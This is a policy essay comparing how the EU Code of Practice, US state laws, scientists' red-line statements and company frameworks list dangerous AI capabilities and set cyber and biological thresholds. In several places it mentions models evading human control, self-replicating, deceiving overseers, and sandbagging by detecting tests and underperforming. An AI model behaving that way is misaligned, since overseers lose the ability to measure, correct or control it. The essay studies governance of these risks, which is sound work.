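Anyone with a stake in the Code could comment. A consultation before the first draft drew 427 submissions, and a survey about that draft drew 354. The chairs also held workshops for AI providers, led meetings of four working groups, and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. Catelijne Muller presented ALLAI's views to the working groups several times.

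Public comment can bring in people whom an expert panel would miss, such as a patients' group or a small software company. It can't measure the level of agreement, because commenters are self-selected and nobody asks them all the same question. If 300 of the 354 responses had opposed an entry, most experts might have disliked it, or one industry might have been well organised. The chairs had to judge the arguments themselves, and they explained some of their decisions in notes in the second draft.

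They also had to work fast. Comments on the first draft were due on 28 November 2024, and the second draft came out three weeks later. The chairs warned readers not to treat unchanged passages as settled, because they might not have got to those passages yet.

### How the list changed between drafts

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six systemic risks and, in the same section, asked readers what criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic. The second draft listed the considerations the drafters had used. Some came from the AI Act's definition. Others were practical: whether major international frameworks already recognise the risk, whether a model's developer can meaningfully assess it, and whether earlier work has shown that at least some aspects of it can be assessed.

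The practical criteria favour familiar risks. The second draft gives four examples of documents that could show international recognition, including the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Even a serious danger would be hard to include if nobody had written about it yet.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
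|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed, for large-scale sophisticated attacks | Specified |
| CBRN | Listed, for weapons attacks | Listed, for weapons attacks | Specified, for attacks or accidents |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Specified |
| Automated AI research | Separate entry | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Listed, with disinformation and loss of trust in the media | Listed, for large-scale harmful manipulation | Specified |
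| Discrimination | Listed | Listed | An example to consider when looking for other risks |

The drafts also list capabilities that could be sources of these risks. The first draft called them "dangerous model capabilities". The second removed the word "dangerous" and explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves, because many also have beneficial uses.

The first draft included some form of eight of the nine capabilities in Shevlane's 2023 list, leaving out only political strategy. The two lists aren't independent, because they share authors.

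### The dispute over discrimination

The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to an optional list, which already included privacy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in detail in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The group quotes the drafters' explanation that other laws, or other parts of the AI Act, deal better with the optional risks.

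The dispute was over the word "specific" in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a narrow reading, discrimination doesn't qualify, because a company can discriminate against job applicants with a five-year-old model.

CDT replied that the danger also grows with a model's reach. If thousands of recruitment tools use the same advanced model, they may all reject the same applicants. It also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers, which suggests that some discrimination does increase with a model's scale. As for other laws, the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million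 monthly users in the EU, so a developer that only sells its model to other businesses would not have to do one.

CDT's examples show that the drafters couldn't rule out discrimination as a category, even if they don't show that all of it is specific to advanced models. The change also had practical consequences, because the third draft required companies to define an unacceptable level for each risk on the main list but not for the optional ones.

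Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the third draft of the Code, repeated the company's earlier concerns about the selected risks. It argued that regular updates to the Code should let companies focus on more immediate problems instead of predicting technology years ahead. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, said some provisions were too complex or went beyond the Act.

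The final text looks like a compromise. It leaves discrimination out of the four specified risks but includes it among the examples that companies must draw on when they look for other risks. The drafters also added an entry for capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights.

This kind of negotiation lets the people affected object before the list takes effect. But it makes the list harder to interpret as expert opinion. A reader might conclude that the drafters thought discrimination was less harmful than manipulation, when the argument was largely about what the law allowed them to include.

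### Four specified risks and a duty to find others

The final list is in an appendix to the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A company that signs the Code must always assess four risks:

- **CBRN:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier to build.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
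- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company must also look for other systemic risks. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using sources such as research, incident reports and information from the AI Office. It then examines the nature and causes of each and decides which are systemic.

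Suppose a developer learns that its chatbot has encouraged delusions in hundreds of vulnerable users. Public mental health is one of the examples in the appendix, so the developer adds this risk to its draft list. It then checks the risk for three essential characteristics: whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities, whether it significantly affects the EU market, and whether its effects can spread at scale. If an older, weaker model encourages delusions just as readily, the developer could argue that the risk lacks the first characteristic and drop it. That argument would be much weaker if the problem appeared only in the developer's newest model, which remembers months of conversation.

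CDT's objection still applies to the final text, because the word "specific" can exclude a serious harm at this stage too. The company makes the decision, but the AI Office can check it. Signatories must give the office an unredacted copy of their safety framework and report how they have applied it.

To help with this search, the appendix lists 14 capabilities that could create risk. Some, such as offensive cyber skills, would belong on any list of dangerous AI capabilities, but almost every advanced model has others, such as using tools or processing images. So the list is more useful as a checklist for thinking about how harm could happen than as a list of capabilities to restrict.

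Legal authority matters most for the four specified risks, because a signatory can't leave one out by arguing that the science is immature. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared company frameworks with the Code in late 2025, Anthropic's policy still described persuasive AI as too poorly understood to include.

The number of companies covered also matters. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. A company worth billions can afford an open-ended search for unlisted risks, but a small developer would probably assess the four compulsory ones and do little more.

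### Laws that define the harm

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" by the harm that could result. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

Under SB 53, the harm must also come from a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyber attack or to a crime such as murder or theft. The law doesn't specify which skills to test for, but large developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

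New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different threshold. It defined "critical harm" as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people", or at least $1 billion in damages. New York has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027.

A law that defines dangerous capabilities by the amount of harm they could cause still applies when models learn new ways to cause it. If a law named only the discovery of software flaws, it would miss a model that learned to shut down hospitals by some other method. A threshold of $1 billion in damage covers both. Legislators can also reasonably decide whether the threshold should be 50 people or 100, a question that expertise in virology can't settle.

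The drawback, as with any risk threshold, is that developers can't test for it directly. They still have to decide which capabilities could lead to 50 deaths. Legislators can require companies to answer this question, which is the hardest one, but the answer still comes from the companies' own lists.

The definitions also exclude some harms that the EU covers. An AI campaign that swung an election without injuring anyone or damaging property would not meet either American threshold, but it could count as harmful manipulation under the Code. On cyber attacks, the California law covers only a model that attacks without meaningful human oversight, whereas the Code also covers one that helps human hackers who supervise every step.

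### Red lines drawn by invited scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of private meetings between scientists, mainly from China and Western countries. At the meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants signed a statement with five red lines for AI systems:

- copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increasing their own power and influence
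- substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyber attacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently misleading their designers or regulators about whether they could cross any of the other lines

The organisers invited the participants, who discussed the text and then signed it. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Their prominence brought the statement more attention than an anonymous survey would have received, and their nationalities showed that researchers on both sides of a geopolitical rivalry share these worries.

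However, unanimous support from an invited group is weak evidence of how common a view is among experts. As with Saeri's survey, sceptics have less reason to take part, and anyone who disagrees with a statement can decline to sign it. A joint signature also doesn't show how strongly each person supports each line. If Bengio had rated power-seeking at 5 and another participant had rated it at 3, a Delphi study would have recorded the difference.

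The short wording makes agreement possible but leaves the red lines hard to apply. An AI agent that rents extra computing power to finish a task has increased its resources, but the statement contains no test for whether it did so "unduly". The line on cyber attacks is clearer, and a model may have reached it by September 2026, since OpenAI had placed Astra in its highest tier for cyber capabilities. The statement has no legal force, so OpenAI's response depended on its own framework.

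### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus came from a larger meeting with a different purpose. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it as an agreement on research priorities that does not cover AI policy. The government of Singapore organised the meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, academics, campaigners, and officials from government AI safety institutes.

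The text began as a synthesis of the International AI Safety Report and other recent work on research priorities. The organisers sent it to a steering committee of 14 people and to everyone at the conference, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken feedback. Delphi studies also use repeated rounds, but Bengio and colleagues don't mention anonymous ratings or a numerical rule for consensus. They say they designed the document to bring together points of broad agreement.

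This method works well for finding research that competitors can support, but less well for showing where they disagree, because the easiest way to handle an objection is to soften or remove a sentence. The list of contributors also shows only who took part, not who would defend each priority. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, describes some disagreements among experts.

The Consensus names capabilities that researchers should assess: knowledge of cyber attacks and CBRN weapons, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research, and unconstrained autonomy. It cites Shevlane's 2023 paper and the International AI Safety Report, among others, for this list, so it adds little independent support to either. The people involved also overlap, since Bengio and Yao both signed the Beijing red lines and sat on the Consensus's steering committee.

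One of the research priorities is to define "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control. Two years after the Beijing statement, scientists were still looking for testable versions of its red lines.

### Have governments agreed on a shared list?

The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, which 27 countries and the EU supported, is probably the closest thing governments have to an agreed list. It singled out models that could help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. China attended the summit but did not sign.

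*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the major powers are converging on four risks: cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and highly autonomous systems. These closely match the EU's four. It cites separate laws, standards and guidance in places including China, South Korea, Brazil, India and the United Arab Emirates.

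That is evidence that governments have similar concerns, but not that they have reached an agreement. No government in this account has accepted another's definitions or promised to test for the same things. One heading, "the four risks nobody disputes", also overstates the case, because the piece describes the risk from autonomous systems as the most debated of the four. Manipulation may not be undisputed either, since California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include it.

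The United States and China have moved a little closer since then. According to GCSP, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In September they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Their next exchange is due by November.

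These talks do not appear to have produced a joint list of capabilities so far. An incident channel could eventually lead to one, because the two governments will need to decide what counts as a reportable incident. They do not yet use the same name for the talks. Washington calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026) reports that the Chinese statement refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

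## Where do the lists agree, and where do they differ?

The lists agree most on biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research and loss of control, which appear in some form on all six lists in the table below. Cyber attacks appear on five. The lists agree much less about persuasion, and only the 272-expert study includes concentration of power. Even when two lists name the same danger, their thresholds for acting on it can be very different.

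In the table, "listed" means an item has its own entry. "Part" means the item falls under a broader entry, or the list covers only one form of it. The OpenAI column includes the company's research categories as well as its tracked ones. The EU column covers only the four risks that every company signing the Code of Practice must assess.

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Shevlane and colleagues | 272-expert study | EU Code |
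|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Listed | Listed | Part (CBRN) | Part (weapons acquisition) | Part (weapons and cyberattacks) | Part (CBRN) |
| Cyber attack | Listed | Absent | Listed | Listed | Part (weapons and cyberattacks) | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part (automated research) | Listed | Listed | Part (dangerous capabilities) | Part (loss of control) |
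| Loss of control or self-replication | Listed (research category) | Listed (misaligned systems) | Part (stealth and situational awareness) | Listed | Part (dangerous capabilities) | Listed |
| Deception | Part (sandbagging) | Part (misaligned systems) | Part (stealth and situational awareness) | Listed | Part (dangerous capabilities) | Part (harmful manipulation) |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Absent | Absent | Listed | Listed | Part (dangerous capabilities) | Listed |
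| Situational awareness | Absent | Absent | Part (stealth and situational awareness) | Listed | Part (dangerous capabilities) | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Listed | Absent |

Some of these marks are debatable. Sandbagging, for example, is only one way for a model to deceive people. Shevlane and colleagues listed political strategy, which could help someone concentrate power, but not the concentration of power itself. OpenAI's column may change when the company finishes rewriting its framework.

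Five of the eight marks in the expert study's column depend on one category, "dangerous capabilities". The contents of that category come mostly from Shevlane and colleagues, so matches between the study's column and theirs are weak evidence of independent agreement.

### Why companies and panels list different dangers

A company uses its list to decide what to test its models for and which safeguards to add, so the company favours dangers that it can measure and reduce in the model itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI includes a capability only if it meets all five of the company's criteria, including measurability. Google DeepMind recommends how strongly to protect a model against theft at each of its critical capability levels, which makes sense only for dangers that come from the model.

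The 272-expert study covered all kinds of AI risk, including risks such as power centralisation that depend largely on who owns AI and how people use it. A company that sold its model to every ministry in a country might gain enormous power without any change in the model's test scores.

Company lists may still address the concentration of power indirectly. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that automated AI research could concentrate power further, and all three companies cover that capability. Their safeguards may not help much, though, because a company that automated its own research and perfectly protected the resulting model from theft would stop criminals from getting it but still have all the power itself.

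Testers can try to measure situational awareness, but it is dangerous mainly in combination with other capabilities. Google DeepMind pairs it with stealth in a lower-tier level, which a model reaches when the company can no longer rule out that the two abilities would let the model significantly undermine human control.

### Does this explain the split over persuasion?

Google DeepMind fits the explanation well, because it added manipulation to its list after developing tests for it. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups in which a model steers them. The researchers then measure the participants' behaviour and measure their attitudes again. They assess both how well the manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it.

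OpenAI fits this pattern less well. It removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework even though it could test its own models with a similar experiment and already has a safeguard in its limits on political campaigning with its products.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation as well as for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. The EU Code requires companies to assess manipulation. Unlike testability, this requirement can explain why OpenAI covers persuasion in one document and omits it from the other.

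Anthropic did something similar with cyber attacks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but its separate compliance framework has tiers of cyber risk, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Anterola and colleagues add that Anthropic still tests its models' cyber skills.

Testability therefore explains why no company lists concentration of power, but not why their lists differ. Those differences depend more on how each company defines severe harm and what the law requires it to cover.

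### The same cyber danger, different thresholds

Anterola and colleagues compared the three companies' cyber thresholds, which the table below paraphrases. Google DeepMind has kept the same wording in its current framework.

| Company and level | What a model must be able to do | Compared with what? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Not stated |
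| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No threshold | Not applicable |

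OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's only level describe roughly the same danger, but OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm would follow. A model that can break into reasonably well-protected networks by itself would reach OpenAI's High level, but it might not reach Google DeepMind's if most companies have good backups and recover within an hour. A different model might automate nothing but advise skilled criminals so well on which hospital systems to lock that their attacks do twice the damage. It could reach Google DeepMind's level without reaching OpenAI's.

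This difference affected how company policies applied to two models released in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute and other researchers test models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack fully. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview's result triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

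This comparison covers only what the two policies required, not everything the companies did. Ten attempts are also too few to rank the models reliably, and an earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview recorded three successes. But none of the earlier models that Anterola and colleagues list had ever completed the attack, so both releases were a clear change.

The gap between the companies matters more now that OpenAI has placed Astra at its Critical level for cyber capabilities. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent level, so nobody can use their frameworks to check whether one of their models has reached that level.

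Jackson and colleagues found similar problems across a larger group of developers. Amazon's cyber threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker, for example, while one of Microsoft's covers low- to medium-skilled attackers. Many thresholds use words like "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them. Some developers have used numbers. The thresholds of Magic, an AI coding company, included a tenfold reduction in the cost of finding unknown flaws. OpenAI's 2023 framework proposed that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an attacker's productivity on important tasks. OpenAI later dropped this test, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

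### The "non-expert uplift" threshold in biology

The companies' wording is more similar for biology. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), six developers' frameworks contained versions of the same threshold. A model reaches it when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum calls this an emerging consensus.

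The consensus does not define "significantly". The Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement, which makes their results hard to compare. One company could set the limit at a 20% better chance of success and another at a tenfold improvement, and both could adopt the consensus wording.

The companies also describe the user differently. OpenAI's threshold concerns "novices" with a basic technical background, while Google DeepMind's concerns people with low to medium resources. Anterola and colleagues think Google DeepMind means a similar level of expertise. But skill and money are different, so an expert with little money would fit Google DeepMind's description better than OpenAI's.

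Companies can struggle to apply even the thresholds they wrote themselves. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident about whether a model had passed its lower threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. It added that, on a literal reading of the upper threshold, many existing models already gave "significant help" with novel weapons. Anthropic rejected that reading because it didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording.

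Companies have also reached different conclusions under similarly worded thresholds. As a precaution, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI later treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. Gemini may have been less capable in this area, but the thresholds are too vague for an outsider to tell whether the models or the standards differed.

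The Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards. It doesn't treat the threshold as proof of danger, because a model's advice may not be enough for someone without a laboratory or materials. It also wants developers to combine several kinds of test, because no single result is likely to be conclusive.

### What should a model's added risk be compared with?

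Developers measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline for biology is the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used online resources from 2023 in the policy the Forum reviewed in 2025. Amazon compares a model with other research and tools publicly available at the time.

A fixed baseline year avoids the "boiling frog" problem of many small increases adding up, which the Forum calls a "shifting goalpost", but it goes out of date. By 2035, evaluators comparing a new model with the tools of 2021 might attribute to the model help that anyone could get from free software. The Forum considers the question unresolved.

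The dispute is sharpest when the existing tools include competitors' AI models. Suppose criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year without AI, and one company's model raises the total to 150. A second company then releases an equally capable model, which adds only two attacks compared with the tools already available. Withdrawing either model would prevent only two attacks, so each company can truthfully say that its own model makes almost no difference. But withdrawing both would prevent 52 of the 152 attacks, or about a third.

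Jackson and colleagues object that comparing AI models with earlier ones can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. They say most companies' frameworks use this approach, but that is overstated for biology, where OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed years as the baseline. The criticism applies better to decisions about releasing a model.

Google DeepMind, for example, uses both kinds of baseline. It defines its misuse thresholds by comparison with a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. If so, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

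That reasoning is partly right, because refusing to answer a question protects nobody if an equally good model will answer it. It also means that a careless competitor can make a threshold ineffective. Google DeepMind treats other models as one consideration among several, but doesn't specify how much weight it gives them.

### Translating thresholds into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a way to compare thresholds that use different wording. They estimate the harm that a model would add in an average year:

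**expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success**

For example, if criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into company networks, 1% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, the expected harm is $50 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $100 million, so the model adds $50 million a year.

The probability of success can be the product of the probabilities at several stages. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a network, then a 25% chance of reaching the important files, and a 20% chance of stealing them unnoticed, the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 1%. A model that doubled the chance at any one stage would raise the overall chance to 2%.

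If the model also doubled the number of attempts to 2,000, the total harm would be $200 million, of which the model would have added $150 million.

Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a number that depends on how the company releases the model. The number is 1 for public access through the company's servers. If only vetted customers could use the model and this cut the added harm by 90%, the number would be 0.1, and the $50 million would fall to $5 million. The number can be above 1 for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards.

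This puts OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds on the same scale. The model in the example might automate attacks well enough to reach OpenAI's High level, but $50 million of added harm would be far below a limit of $1 billion. Google DeepMind would still have to define "severe scale" as a number before anyone could apply its threshold this way.

### The results for cyber attacks

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to that cost. About 73% of the increase would come from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware.

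The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves and call the result illustrative. They are confident only that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm, the damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Using the lowest estimate of the cost of cybercrime, the added harm would still be about $13.6 billion. But that check changes only the cost estimate, and the result also depends on their assumptions about how much AI helps attackers. California's threshold also applies to a single incident, whereas their figure is the total harm from a year of mostly small ones.

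The calculation also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. If defensive tools prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues hope to replace their assumptions with data on real incidents, audits of safeguards, and expert estimates collected through the IDEA protocol.

Jackson and colleagues suggest a more flexible model called a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. If a test showed that a new AI model wrote more convincing phishing messages, for example, the network would update the chance of a successful attack and everything that depends on it. This could help with a weakness in the simpler calculation, which adds up different crimes as if they were separate, even though criminals may steal passwords in one attack and use them in another. Experts would still have to use their judgement to supply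 the network's probabilities.

Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum cyber threshold that doesn't depend on a dollar figure. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the 32-step attack at all within a fixed computing budget. The budget matters because models do better when they can work longer. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed this threshold in April.

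The researchers would require the lower end of a confidence interval (the range of success rates consistent with the test) to be above zero, so that one lucky success doesn't decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. A model with a 1% chance of completing the attack on each attempt would have about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the wording, and Anterola and colleagues rightly want testers to fix it in advance.

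The researchers don't estimate harm from automated AI research, because nothing like it has happened before. They suggest a threshold of AI progress at least five times faster than the existing trend for at least three months. They argue that this is compatible with all three companies' wording, partly because Google DeepMind doesn't define how much faster "substantially accelerating" is. This threshold can confirm that research has sped up, but it can't give much warning, because the acceleration must already have lasted three months.

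### Why biology did not get a number

Anterola and colleagues could not produce a similar estimate for biological weapons because they had almost no data for any part of the formula. There have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has observed how often a complete modern attack succeeds, and the harm from one is hypothetical. Researchers can correct a cyber estimate against records of real break-ins, but they have no comparable records for biological attacks.

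Experts can still give estimates, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of epidemic risk. But those forecasts cover the whole route from a model to an epidemic and don't show which stages AI would make easier. Anterola and colleagues want a separate estimate for each stage, compared with an explicit baseline and checked across several companies. They found no published study that met all these conditions.

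Existing tests don't fill the gap either. The best models score about 52% on a virology troubleshooting test, compared with about 22% for experts, but the test covers only part of what an attacker would need to do. Anthropic's trials cover more of the process. In these, Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's limit of 2. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so these differences could be due to chance. A model might also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

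A high score on one stage may have little effect on the overall risk. If a model made planning an attack easy, but a later practical stage succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, the overall chance of success could not exceed one in 1,000. Anterola and colleagues think that practical obstacles still limit the danger, though they warn that laboratory automation and specialised biological AI tools are weakening these obstacles. An attacker may also have more than one way to complete a stage. If two independent methods each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%, so considering only one method would underestimate the risk.

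For now, the researchers can only describe the threshold they would like to set. A model would cross it if experts estimated that it greatly increased the chance of a successful attack, perhaps doubling it, by helping with the practical stages that currently stop most attackers. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on how to measure this.

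## Is expert consensus a better basis than developers' own judgement?

Expert consensus is probably the better basis for a minimum list that every developer must cover, because a developer, unlike an independent panel, can save money by leaving things out. Developers are better placed to notice new capabilities, since they see a model first. No study appears to have compared the two, for example by checking whether a panel or a company better predicted in 2023 what models could do in 2026. The arguments therefore rest mostly on incentives and on how companies have treated their own lists.

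### Conflicts of interest

Every entry on a company's list can delay a release, so the company has a financial reason to keep the list short. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues at the OECD, GovAI and the University of Oxford surveyed 166 experts in September and October 2024 about 98 statements on AI thresholds. Scores ranged from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The second-highest average, 1.54, was for the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. The experts also agreed that companies might downplay risks to stay below a threshold, with an average score of 1.44.

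Defenders of company lists can answer that a conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's work, but not necessarily to give the work to someone else. Companies prepare their own financial accounts, for example, and independent auditors examine them. Developers also have selfish reasons to list a dangerous capability, because a disaster traced to their model could ruin them. Outsiders have interests too, since a virologist may find it easier to get research funding if their subject is on the list.

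That answer works only if companies give auditors something to examine. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored more than 10% for explaining why they left risks out.

### Freedom to revise the list alone

A company can also shorten its list without a vote from outside experts, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion and Anthropic did when it removed its references to cyber. Stelling and colleagues report a more troubling case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its February 2025 draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out.

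The timing doesn't prove a motive, but xAI could not have removed the thresholds by itself if a panel had controlled them. Google DeepMind made a smaller change of the same kind in 2025. Its threshold for automated AI research had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The next version mentioned only acceleration "from historical rates".

Some early thresholds were probably wrong, and requiring a panel to approve every correction would keep the mistakes in place for longer. Stelling and colleagues accept that a revision can reflect learning, and object mainly to unexplained changes. They contrast these with Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally but came with a long public explanation. A change log that gave reasons would therefore meet much of their objection without a panel, but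 not all of it, because a company could still make a bad change and explain it clearly.

Law can make developers' promises harder to break. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. But the developer can still amend the framework, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to promise less.

### Lists that outsiders cannot compare

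Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on private internal tests, so outsiders can't verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. If two developers claim to meet similar commitments, a government choosing between their models may have no way to tell which developer is stricter. If an expert panel decided which capabilities were on the list, each company would at least have to answer the same questions.

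Listing the same capabilities wouldn't be enough, however. Several companies already use nearly the same words for their biological thresholds and still apply them differently. An expert panel would also have to agree on the tests and the pass marks, which is much harder than agreeing that cyber attacks are dangerous. A standards body could set those just as well, so this argument supports common tests at least as much as it supports expert consensus.

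### Pressure to match the weakest competitor

Suppose two companies each need two months to build safeguards against a newly listed capability. If only one waits, it loses $200 million in sales to the other, but if both wait, neither loses customers. Each might be willing to wait, but only if it can count on the other to wait too.

Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind saying that its framework will reduce risk effectively for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. With a common minimum, each company would know what its competitors also have to do, and a weak list would be easy to spot. At present, a company can match a competitor's lower standard while claiming to keep its own commitments.

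But a panel can only publish its list, and some developers would probably ignore it. According to Stelling and colleagues, six companies that promised frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published them. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. If one serious competitor stays out, the others face the same pressure as before. A binding rule would relieve that pressure, but a government could base the rule on its own list as easily as on a panel's.

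### Legitimacy and the survey of experts

People who never chose to run a risk have a claim to some say in it, which is a democratic argument for not leaving the decision to a company. The experts in the survey largely agreed. Of the 98 statements, they disagreed most strongly with the one that said AI companies alone should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds? | Average score (−2 to 2) |
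|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

The survey was about thresholds, not lists, and someone might trust companies to name the dangerous capabilities but still want outsiders to decide how much capability is too much. The survey also had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and some participants doubted that they are.

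The most popular option, as Schuett and colleagues described it, was panels that bring together governments, AI companies, academics, civil society and the people affected, rather than expert panels like those used in Delphi studies. The experts gave only moderate support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), about the same as for cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Their answers support sharing the decision widely more than deferring to specialists.

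The choice of respondents may also have favoured the panels. Of the 379 people the researchers invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, which exists to advise on policy. People who already sit on advisory bodies may think well of them.

The published results don't show whether respondents from the private sector defended the companies' role, as one might expect them to. Schuett and colleagues report five differences between these respondents and everyone else, all on other questions.

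| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
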